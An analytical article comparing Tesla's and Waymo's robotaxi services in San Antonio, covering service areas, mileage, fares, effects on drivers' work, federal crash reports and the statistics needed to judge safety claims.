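Waymo's cars returned to San Antonio in late summer, at first without customers, and were picking up passengers again by 17 September (Karlis, 2026, *Waymo resumes picking up San Antonio customers*). Waymo had made its weather alerts react faster to heavy rain and improved how its software detects floodwater and changes course. The car in the April incident had already detected the water, so better detection alone would not have saved it. The new response to floodwater matters more, and it is unclear whether a car on a fast road will now stop.

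On 14 October Waymo opened its San Antonio service, including airport trips, to everyone. This ended a waiting list that CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo scraps San Antonio waitlist for self-driving robotaxi rides* (2026) called long. Waymo said it had welcomed "hundreds of thousands of riders" in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa since opening there.

Probably less than half of those riders were in San Antonio. In June, Waymo's 3,500 cars nationwide made 500,000 trips a week, or about 20 trips per car per day. At that rate, 36 cars in San Antonio would have completed about 60,000 trips in the roughly 80 days the service ran.

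According to *San Antonio teens can now open their own Waymo accounts* (Dutta, 2026), teenagers in San Antonio have been able to hail Waymo's cars on their own since 2 December. Many of them cannot drive, so they could become regular customers.

### The two services side by side

The areas in the table are Robotaxi Tracker's figures, as Schock reported them on the day Tesla launched.

| | Tesla | Waymo |
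|---|---|---|
| Public service | Since 9 November 2026 | Since 24 February 2026, with a pause from April to September |
| Service area | 274 square miles (November 2026) | 59 square miles (November 2026) |
| Airport | Reportedly no service (November 2026) | Open to all riders since 14 October 2026 |
| Cars | No figure from Tesla | "A few dozen" (September 2026) |
| Hours | From 5 a.m. on launch day, 9 November 2026; closing time unclear | No local hours in Axios' launch report (February 2026) |
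| Access | Tesla's Robotaxi app (November 2026) | Waymo's app, for everyone since 14 October 2026; teen accounts since 2 December 2026 |
| Staff in the car | Probably none, but Tesla did not say (November 2026) | None (since February 2026) |
| Remote staff | Can advise and, at low speed, drive (March 2026) | Can only advise (March 2026) |

Tesla's zone is 4.6 times as large as Waymo's, which has hardly grown since February. Even the lowest estimate of the part of Tesla's zone where riders can book, 162 square miles, is nearly three times the size of Waymo's zone. Tesla is therefore the only robotaxi service available to many people in the northern suburbs, between the two ring roads.

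The larger zone also allows longer trips, which makes highway access matter more. Under Tesla's first responder plan for Texas, its robotaxis may drive on all public roads, while Waymo started in San Antonio on surface streets only. A trip from Loop 1604 to downtown could take much longer without the highway.

Waymo leads on airport service and on experience in the city, though that experience includes the flood. It probably also has more cars per square mile. If "a few dozen" means 36, Waymo has one car for every 1.6 square miles. To match that density, Tesla would need about 116 cars over 190 square miles, which is near the middle of the estimates for its bookable area, or 167 over the whole zone.

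If Tesla had 30 cars in its bookable area, it would have almost four times as much area per car as Waymo. If the same share of each company's cars were free, a Tesla would have to drive about twice as far on average to reach a rider. The extra distance could cancel much of the benefit of Tesla's larger area for a rider downtown, where both companies operate.

The two services' hours are hard to compare. Waymo runs around the clock in its older markets, and the city's airport director mentioned early-morning flights when he welcomed the company in October, but neither fact establishes how late Waymo runs in downtown San Antonio. Tesla's start time applied to its first day and may not be its daily schedule.

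### Musk's claim of victory

In late October Musk wrote on X that the race with Waymo "was never a real contest", in reply to a post with a Robotaxi Tracker chart of driverless miles. Tesla's cars had just driven more miles in Austin in one week than Waymo's usually did, according to *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026).

The chart is more reliable than the site's fleet counts, which depend partly on people spotting cars, because it takes its mileage from Tesla's weekly safety report and Waymo's quarterly safety data. The table below uses the companies' figures, which count only driving without a safety monitor or human driver.

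| Driverless miles | Tesla | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Austin, per week | 438,000 (week to 18 October 2026) | 406,000 (average, April to June 2026) |
| All cities, per week | 558,000 (best week up to late October 2026) | 3.90 million (average, April to June 2026) |
| All cities, total | 3.1 million (22 January to 18 October 2026) | 271.3 million (2020 to June 2026) |

Musk was comparing Tesla's best week in Austin with Waymo's average from the spring. Tesla's mileage had risen 30% in a week, so the previous week's total was about 337,000 miles, below Waymo's average. Waymo's mileage may have changed by October. It publishes its data about three months after each quarter ends, so its October mileage should appear around the end of March 2027.

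Waymo's spring average may also have been unusually low, because it covers weeks when the company kept its cars off some faster roads after the San Antonio flood. Still, Tesla had matched Waymo's spring mileage in a large city only nine months after its first rides there without monitors.

Nationally, Waymo drove about seven times as many miles per week as Tesla. Phoenix, the Bay Area and Los Angeles each had more Waymo miles than Tesla's whole network. Tesla drove relatively few driverless miles outside Austin when it added San Antonio. If its Austin and national figures come from the same week, Austin accounted for 78% of its driverless miles, and the five other cities with driverless service shared 120,000 miles, an average of 24,000 each. About 22 Waymo cars would cover 24,000 miles in a week at the company's national average in the spring of about 1,100 miles per car.

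The gap may have narrowed since then. On 2 December Kothari reported that Tesla's robotaxis had passed 10 million autonomous miles. If that total counts the same kind of driving as the 3.1 million in October, Tesla averaged more than a million miles a week in between, over a quarter of Waymo's spring figure. But the total may also include rides with a monitor in the car, in which case the increase was smaller.

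Waymo leads Tesla in fleet size as well as mileage. Waymo had 3,500 cars in June, while Robotaxi Tracker counted 666 for Tesla in November. Sources differ on Waymo's total. *Houston, We Have a Robotaxi* (Gil, 2026) gives about 3,000 for June, and the recall a month earlier covered 3,791, perhaps because it included cars not yet carrying passengers.

Tesla has expanded so quickly that old comparisons can mislead. In June, Axios reported that an index by the firm Autnmy AI ranked Waymo first among robotaxi companies, followed by the Chinese companies Apollo Go, Pony.ai and WeRide, with Tesla fifth. At the time, Tesla had driverless cars in three cities. By mid-November, its service had also reached Fort Worth, San Antonio and three cities in Florida. Waymo grew too, reaching 14 cities in September, according to its *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026).

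### How each company expects to grow

Musk argues that Tesla's approach is cheaper and easier to expand, according to City AM's *Musk’s robotaxi launch*. Tesla builds its own cars and leaves out lidar, while Waymo buys cars from other manufacturers and adds its own sensors and computers. In July 2026, Waymo was still testing one new model, the Hyundai Ioniq 5, with a specialist on board (Waymo, 2026).

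The number of new Cybercabs is good evidence for Tesla's account. By the end of November, less than three months after the model entered service, Tesla had registered 1,107 of them in Texas, equal to nearly a third of Waymo's June fleet. If Tesla can operate most of them, a shortage of cars will not limit it for long.

Waymo's method takes longer in each city. Human drivers map the streets before the cars drive themselves, specialists flag unusual local situations, and engineers test the software in a virtual copy of the city, according to CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo officially launches self-driving robotaxis in San Antonio*. Waymo also compares the software's performance in each new place with an established baseline. In San Antonio, Waymo took nine months to go from the first road tests to the first public riders.

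Tesla named San Antonio as one of its next markets only twelve days before the launch, but it had been seeking approval for a charging lot there since at least July. Waymo opened service in four cities on one day in February and in three more in September. CultureMap San Antonio reported that Waymo wanted to exceed a million paid trips a week by the end of 2026, about twice its June figure.

Waymo had been testing in San Antonio for almost a year when one of its cars drove into a flooded road, one of the city's best-known dangers. The incident is evidence against Waymo's claim that its careful preparation finds local problems in time. It does not show that Tesla's quicker method is safer, because Tesla's cars in San Antonio had not yet been through a spring storm season.

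Waymo had to limit its cars in other cities after one accident in San Antonio because the cars share software. A company that expands faster has more cars on the road when a shared fault is discovered.

They also disagree about which driving experience is most useful. *Tesla Has 2 Million Mobile Cameras* (Sirois, 2026) contrasts the video from Tesla's customers with the paid driverless miles that Waymo collects. Customers' cars encounter many more rare situations, in many more places, but their drivers usually step in before a mistake becomes serious. Waymo's cars have driven much less, but their record includes what happens when nobody steps in.

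Staffing could limit either company. When Tesla launched in Austin, Paul Miller, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told City AM that without a big improvement in FSD the company would need "an army of remote operators". The software has improved since then, but if each remote operator can look after only a few cars, wages will use up much of the saving from cheaper vehicles.

### Fares

Tesla charged a flat fare of $4.20 in Austin in June 2025, which came to $1.40 a mile on a three-mile ride. The same fare would make little sense in San Antonio, where Tesla's zone is nearly 14 times as large as its first one in Austin. On a 15-mile trip, it would bring in 28 cents a mile, well below the 70 cents a mile that the IRS allowed for business use of a car in 2025. Tesla has since switched to dynamic pricing, so the fare depends on the trip and demand.

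Waymo's Bonelli told Axios in February that its fares in San Antonio would be "comparable" to those of Uber and Lyft. Waymo riders don't tip, so a trip with a similar fare can still cost them less. For someone who usually tips 20%, a trip with a $15 fare costs $18 with a human driver and $15 with Waymo.

Waymo also doesn't pay the driver bonuses that can cause price swings on other apps, according to Axios, but high prices have other causes. When hundreds of people leave a downtown convention at once, a fleet of a few dozen cars cannot serve them all, so the company has to raise fares, make people wait or turn some of them away. Uber and Lyft can use higher fares to bring more drivers onto the road, but a robotaxi company cannot quickly add cars to its fleet.

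A low fare can also come with a long wait. Suppose Tesla offers a trip for $12 with a 20-minute wait, while Waymo charges $15 and arrives in eight minutes. The two offers are equally good for a rider who values time at $15 an hour, because the extra 12 minutes are worth $3. A rider in a hurry would choose Waymo, while someone waiting at home might well prefer Tesla.

Screenshots of single fares are therefore weak evidence of which service is cheaper. A fair test would involve requesting the same trips from Tesla, Waymo, Uber and Lyft at the same moment, repeated on different days and at different hours, and recording the wait as well as the price. It would also require counting the times when an app offered no car, because a company that refuses its least profitable trips can look cheap on the rest.

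### What robotaxis may do to drivers' work

Robotaxis can reduce drivers' earnings by taking some of their trips or by forcing Uber, Lyft and taxi companies to lower fares. Both effects depend on how many drivers stay in the business.

Suppose a driver completes two trips an hour and earns $10 from each. If robotaxis take a tenth of all trips and every driver keeps working, average earnings fall from $20 to $18 an hour. If a tenth of the drivers quit, the others earn $20 again, and only those who quit lose income. A study of only active drivers' hourly pay would then show no effect, although many people had lost work.

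Waymo was probably taking little work from human drivers in San Antonio when Tesla arrived. At the national rate of about 20 trips per car per day, its 36 cars would complete about 730 trips a day. A driver who completes two trips an hour makes 16 in an eight-hour shift, so the fleet would do the work of about 45 full-time drivers. Drivers would lose fewer than 730 trips a day, because some passengers would otherwise have taken a bus, driven themselves or stayed at home.

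Competition from driverless taxis has grown quickly in California. They carried passengers for less than half a million miles a month until mid-2024, but for nearly five million by September 2025, according to Our World in Data's *Track driverless taxi usage in California*. They still accounted for only a fraction of the state's taxi trips. The figures do not cover San Antonio or show how the competition affects drivers' income.

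In Austin and Atlanta, riders book Waymo's cars through Uber, so Uber can send a robotaxi to a customer whom one of its drivers would otherwise have picked up. In San Antonio, riders have to use Waymo's own app, so drivers lose a trip to Waymo only if the customer chooses to leave Uber or Lyft. The platform loses that trip too, which gives it a reason to compete on price.

Uber is also preparing its own robotaxi service with the carmaker Lucid and the self-driving company Nuro. It plans to start in Houston by mid-2027, Gil reports. The partners intend to deploy at least 35,000 cars, and Uber expects to expand the service to dozens of other markets. If San Antonio becomes one of them, Uber drivers there will have to compete with Uber's robotaxis. Uber has a separate plan with Rivian for up to 50,000 robotaxis by 2031.

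Researchers could use Waymo's long pause to measure how robotaxis affect human drivers, by comparing drivers' trips and earnings inside Waymo's zone with those in similar neighbourhoods outside it. If robotaxis take work from drivers, trips and earnings inside the zone should fall relative to those outside after February 2026, recover during the pause and fall again from September.

An effect as small as 700 trips a day would still be difficult to detect, because the Fiesta festival in April and the summer tourist season also change demand. Drivers also move between neighbourhoods, so some of the loss would spread beyond the zone. From 9 November, Tesla's service covers many of the areas researchers would use for comparison, so the cleanest data come from the months before it opened. Uber and Lyft hold most of the trip records such a study would need.

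## What the crash records show

### Tesla's mileage and the word "notable"

On 22 July 2026, Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, told investors that the company's robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 miles without a safety monitor and with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). "Notable" has no fixed meaning in crash reporting, and Elluswamy cannot have meant that there were no crashes at all, because in May a remote operator had driven one of the cars into a tree stump in Houston, where Tesla's service started without monitors. *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its 'Robotaxis,' data shows* (Lambert, 2026) describes the federal report on that crash.

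Elluswamy may have meant that nobody was seriously hurt. Outsiders could easily check that, but over so short a distance it could be luck. He may instead have meant that the software caused no crash, which depends on who decides which driver was at fault.

On 3 September Tesla announced that it had passed one million unsupervised miles. It gave no breakdown by city and no detailed safety data (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). The total reached 3.1 million by 18 October. On 2 December Tesla announced 10 million miles, but called them "autonomous" rather than unsupervised. Kothari writes that the new total might include supervised rides, or even road tests from before the service opened.

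The earlier growth suggests that most of the 10 million miles were unsupervised. The total grew about 2.6-fold in the six weeks before 3 September and 3.1-fold in the next six and a half weeks. Reaching 10 million by 2 December required a similar increase, 3.2-fold in another six and a half weeks. But the total could include a million or two supervised miles without a noticeable change in the growth rate.

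### Forty-three crashes

Motorhead counts 43 robotaxi crashes in the federal reports between July 2025 and September 2026. A safety monitor was in the car in 19 of them, and the other 24 were driverless. Nine of the driverless crashes happened from May to July, nine in August and six in September.

EVwire, an electric vehicle news site, reported that Tesla filed no robotaxi crash reports for June. Motorhead reported three crashes a month for May to July. The two accounts may differ because Motorhead's figure is an average over the three months, or because Tesla filed some reports late.

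Most of the crashes happened at low speed. The average speed in the 17 crashes up to March 2026, all with a monitor on board, was 5.9 miles per hour, according to EVwire. In several, a car, scooter, bus or pedicab hit the Tesla while it was stopped. In others, the Tesla touched something while parking or passing through roadworks. None of the 17 caused a major injury.

EVwire concluded that other drivers were usually to blame. That is plausible when a bus clips the mirror of a stopped car. It is less clear for rear-end crashes, because even an attentive driver can hit a car that brakes for no good reason. Tesla also supplies the description of each crash and has an interest in how it reads.

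Motorhead lists three crashes with injuries, two with a monitor on board and one driverless. The driverless crash and one of the monitored crashes each sent someone to hospital. The driverless one is probably a Dallas case from September, which The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* reproduces. A Model Y with two riders drove over a pothole near roadworks at about 29 miles per hour, and one rider later said they had sought medical care. Tesla filed it as a minor injury with hospitalization. NHTSA requires companies to report such claims even if they have not verified them.

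The form's categories alone suggest something worse than a pothole. The case still isn't trivial, because a human driver would often see a pothole and slow down.

The Cybercab had eight reported crashes by mid-November, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). Four involved driverless cars in Austin. The other four involved cars with a steering wheel, pedals and a human supervisor, in Austin, Tampa, Philadelphia and Lehi, Utah. In one crash, a Cybercab crossed a sidewalk at 3 miles per hour and came down off the curb. In another, a driver hit a Cybercab from behind in traffic. The fastest crash was a collision with a passenger car at 53 miles per hour, for which Tesla listed the injuries as "unknown".

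It is unclear whether the 43 crashes Motorhead counted include the four involving supervised Cybercabs. If the newsletter counted any of those four as driverless, the true number of driverless crashes is a little below 24.

### What Tesla has withheld

Until May 2026, Tesla blacked out its description of every crash. Electrek found that Tesla then refiled all its older reports with the descriptions visible. Before that, supporters and critics had no way to settle whether other drivers or Tesla's software had caused the crashes.

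A monitor was on board in 19 of the crashes. Tesla still does not publish how often its monitors stepped in, so nobody outside the company knows how many more crashes there would have been without them. Tesla also does not publish crash rates or unsupervised mileage for each city.

### No data from San Antonio yet

No published crash report concerns Tesla's service in San Antonio, but it is too early for one to appear. NHTSA publishes the reports with a delay of about a month. In June 2026, for example, the files accompanying its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* ended on 15 May. With that delay, a report of a serious crash from the service's first week would become public in mid-December at the earliest. Reports of minor crashes take longer to appear because companies submit them only once a month.

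Local news would probably cover a bad crash sooner. A scraped bumper in a car park might stay unknown until January.

### NHTSA's investigations

On 9 October 2026 NHTSA began to examine a defect petition, a formal request for an investigation, which alleges that Tesla's robotaxis drive too fast in active school zones. The petition included links to three videos. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), it covers an estimated 1,000 Model Ys and Cybercabs of the 2026 model year, and NHTSA knew of no crashes or injuries from the alleged fault. The agency has not found a defect and must first decide whether to grant the petition.

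The petition is not limited to one city, and the cars run the same software. San Antonio parents have a particular reason to follow the case because Tesla has sought to build its charging lot near an elementary school there.

NHTSA is also investigating whether the Cybercab complies with federal equipment rules, because the car has no steering wheel, mirrors or brake pedal. Fortune (2026) reported in September that the agency opened the investigation the day after the car entered service in Austin. The investigation does not affect the Model Ys that Tesla uses in San Antonio.

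Other investigations concern customers' cars. On 19 June a Model 3 hit a house in Katy, near Houston, and killed a 76-year-old woman. The driver had reportedly been using a driver assistance system. *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that NHTSA opened a special investigation, one of nearly 50 since 2016 into Tesla crashes of this kind. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identified further deaths in the federal records. Autopilot is Tesla's older and simpler driver assistance system.

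NHTSA had also opened broader investigations of FSD in October 2024, after crashes in sun glare, fog and dust, and in October 2025, after reports that cars had run red lights and entered oncoming lanes.

These cases are relevant to San Antonio because the robotaxis run a version of the same software, but they are weak evidence about the service there. The software in a customer's car may be years old, and the driver may have pressed the accelerator. Customers also drive far more miles than the robotaxis do, so some fatal crashes would occur even if the software were very good.

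### How many clean miles it takes

If a fleet has driven n miles without a crash, a true crash rate above about 3/n per mile is hard to believe. At a true rate of r per mile, the chance of driving n miles without a crash is e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 3. Statisticians therefore call 3/n the 95% upper limit on the crash rate.

Even if Elluswamy's claim is entirely correct, the true rate over Tesla's 380,000 miles could have been as high as one notable incident per 127,000 miles. At that rate, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would average more than one serious crash every eleven years, which most people would be unhappy with.

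Human drivers in the United States have roughly one fatal crash every 80 million miles, so a company would need to drive about 240 million miles without one to show that its cars do better. Tesla's 10 million miles are 4% of that, even if all of them were unsupervised. At a million miles a week, Tesla would need another four and a half years to reach 240 million, or less than six months if its fleet grew enough to drive 10 million miles a week.

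Even a fleet with half the human rate of fatal crashes would probably fail this test, because it would have only about a 22% chance of driving 240 million miles without one. After one fatal crash, the company would need about 380 million miles in total to support the same claim.

Researchers can get an answer sooner by counting serious injuries as well as deaths. Waymo uses a human benchmark of 0.21 crashes with serious or fatal injuries per million miles, or one every 4.8 million miles. A fleet would need to drive about 14 million miles without such a crash to show that it beats this rate. Tesla could soon reach that distance across all its cities.

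Reaching 14 million miles in San Antonio alone would take much longer. If Tesla had 30 cars there and each drove 1,100 miles a week, Waymo's national average in the spring, it would take more than eight years. For the foreseeable future, people in San Antonio will have to judge the service's safety mainly by its record elsewhere.

### Has Tesla's crash rate worsened?

The newsletter Motorhead argued on 24 November that Tesla's robotaxis had become less safe than human drivers and that their crashes had grown faster than their mileage. It counts every robotaxi crash in the federal reports, regardless of fault, and estimates nearly two million driverless miles through September. That estimate fits Tesla's announcements of one million miles in early September and 3.1 million in mid-October.

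Over the whole period, the cars were in 24 crashes in two million miles, or one every 83,000 miles. Checking whether the rate rose requires mileage for each month. The table estimates this by assuming that the cars drove the same distance every day between the announcements of 22 July and 3 September.

| Period in 2026 | Driverless miles, estimated | Driverless crashes | Miles per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
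| January to July | 510,000 | 9 | 57,000 |
| August | 450,000 | 9 | 50,000 |
| September | 1 million | 6 | 170,000 |

The crash rate was slightly higher in August than in the months before, but the difference could easily be chance. The rate was much lower in September. If it had been constant over the whole period, there would have been about a 1% chance of so few crashes in September. Late reports could still raise the September count, but it would have to double to bring the month's rate to the average for the whole period.

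Motorhead is therefore right that the number of crashes jumped, but wrong that crashes grew faster than miles driven. The driverless cars also compare reasonably well with the cars that had monitors. In February, Fortune (2026) estimated that Tesla's robotaxis had crashed 14 times in about 800,000 miles, or once every 57,000 miles, when nearly all of them had an employee on board.

The claim that robotaxis crash more often than human drivers depends on which human crash rate is used. Fortune used one from Tesla's own safety reports, a minor collision every 229,000 miles, which would make the robotaxis about four times as likely to crash. But the robotaxi and human rates probably include different kinds of crashes. One Model Y robotaxi in Dallas crashed at 0.4 miles per hour while a remote operator was squeezing it between a concrete mixer and a parked SUV. Many human drivers would never report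 a crash like that, so most statistics on human driving would omit it.

Motorhead also makes an argument about customers' cars. From January to September 2026, Tesla reported 414 crashes in which airbags deployed on city streets and other non-highway roads while driver assistance was on, up 186% from the year before. It reported 536 on highways, up 160%. City driving is harder, and the share of FSD miles driven off the highway rose from 36% to 42% over roughly the same time.

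Here too, whether driving became more dangerous depends on mileage. Given the shift towards city streets, total FSD mileage would have had to grow about 2.5-fold in a year to keep the city crash rate the same, and almost 2.9-fold to keep the highway rate the same. Motorhead says that Tesla's own reports also show fewer miles per collision than before, which suggests that mileage grew more slowly than that. The case that driving became more dangerous is stronger here than for robotaxis, but the larger share of city driving would explain part of the decline in Tesla's overall miles per collision.

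Tesla does not seem to have answered the newsletter, but it says drivers using FSD have nine times fewer major collisions than other human drivers. That comparison covers the software and an attentive owner together, so it does not show how the software performs in San Antonio without one.

### Waymo's safety record

Waymo publishes much more about its crashes than Tesla does. It regularly compares the number of crashes its driverless cars have with the number expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same cities. EVwire summarised the results up to March 2026, after more than 220 million miles. The crash counts in the table were calculated from the percentages and differences in that summary. The intervals are rough and treat the human benchmark as exact, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger.

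| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 48 | 3 | 94% | 82% to 99% |
| Airbag inflated | 373 | 67 | 82% | 77% to 86% |
| Any injury | 862 | 155 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The first row has the widest interval because it is based on about three crashes. Two or three more would change the percentage noticeably, though Waymo's crash rate would still be far below the benchmark.

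In an earlier update with fewer miles, Waymo also reported 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 85% fewer that injured cyclists and 81% fewer that injured motorcyclists. Waymo left Atlanta out of its city-by-city comparison because its cars had driven too few miles there for a statistically significant result. Tesla's service in San Antonio will also have too few miles for one.

Waymo's peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, covers the first 56.7 million miles and divides crashes into 11 types. The biggest improvement was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where the rate of crashes with injuries was 96% lower than the human benchmark (95% interval 87% to 99%) and the rate of crashes with inflated airbags was 91% lower (76% to 98%). This makes sense because many such crashes happen when a driver runs a red light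 or misjudges a gap, and software isn't distracted by a phone. Waymo's cars had no significant increase in any of the 11 types, although this is weak evidence for the rare types.

Waymo is assessing itself, and outsiders can verify only part of its work. They can check its crashes against the federal reports, but they have to trust its mileage figures because NHTSA does not collect mileage from companies. They also have to accept its choice of benchmark. People do not report every minor injury to the police, and researchers who correct for this have to estimate how many are missing. An estimate that is too high would make Waymo look better by comparison. Such errors matter less for serious injuries, which rarely go unrecorded.

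The benchmark also includes drunk drivers, exhausted drivers, and old cars with poor brakes. That is a fair comparison for a city that wants fewer people hurt on its roads. A sober, careful driver in a new car has a lower crash rate than the benchmark, so the advantage over that driver is smaller than 94%.

Injury statistics also leave out a lot of bad driving. Nobody was hurt when a flood swept away an empty Waymo in San Antonio, so the incident would not count in any row of the table. The table would also leave out the times Waymo's cars illegally passed school buses in Austin. CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* notes that Waymo once had to recall more than 1,200 cars because they could drive into chains and gates.

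The same article describes a January 2026 crash in Santa Monica, California, in which a Waymo hit a child who had run out from behind a parked SUV. According to Waymo, the car had braked from about 17 miles per hour to under six before the impact. NHTSA said the child had minor injuries. In crash statistics, this is one injury crash. A human driver might have hit the child harder, but nobody can know that from the count.

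Despite these objections, there is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do, because a modest error in the benchmark could not explain an 82% difference.

### Why the two companies' crash rates are hard to compare

In the autumn of 2025, Electrek calculated that Tesla's robotaxis had one crash every 62,500 miles over their first 250,000 miles. It calculated one every 98,600 miles for Waymo, based on 1,267 crashes in 125 million miles. These figures make Tesla look about one and a half times as dangerous as Waymo.

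Tesla's figure rested on only four crashes, so its 95% interval is wide, from one crash every 24,000 miles to one every 229,000, and includes Waymo's rate. Electrek's comparison was therefore compatible with Tesla crashing less often than Waymo or up to four times as often.

More miles would narrow the interval, but the two numbers would still measure different things. Tesla's cars had employees on board who could stop them, which should have lowered its crash count, while Waymo's driverless cars had none. Waymo's 1,267 reports may also include crashes of test cars with human specialists on board, although its 125 million miles cover only driverless trips.

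All of Tesla's crashes also fall under the looser reporting rule of June 2025, but many of Waymo's happened when it still had to report even small scrapes, which makes Waymo's rate look worse by comparison.

Crash rates also depend heavily on where the cars drive. In Waymo's benchmark, human drivers have 0.10 crashes with serious injuries per million miles in Phoenix and 0.39 in San Francisco, so the same driver could look about four times as dangerous in San Francisco. Most of Tesla's robotaxis operate in Texas and Florida, while Waymo drives a lot in San Francisco and Los Angeles. Speed matters as well, because a fleet that keeps to slow streets may have more scrapes but fewer injuries than one that uses highways.

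Comparing only crashes with injuries is fairer, because a company is less likely to leave those out and the damage threshold doesn't affect them. Waymo had 155 in 220 million miles, or 0.7 per million. Tesla's driverless cars had one in nearly two million miles, by Motorhead's count, or about 0.5 per million. Because Tesla's rate is based on a single crash, its 95% interval runs from almost zero to 2.8 per million, so Tesla's cars could be much safer than Waymo's or four times as likely to injure someone.

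Tesla's whole interval is below the human benchmark for Waymo's cities, which is about 3.9 injury crashes per million miles. This is the most encouraging number in Tesla's record, and it comes from a critic's count. But if human drivers on the roads Tesla uses have half as many injury crashes per mile as in Waymo's cities, their rate would be about two per million miles, which is inside Tesla's interval. Two or three more injuries would also change the result. The count ends in September, before Tesla drove most of its 10 million miles.
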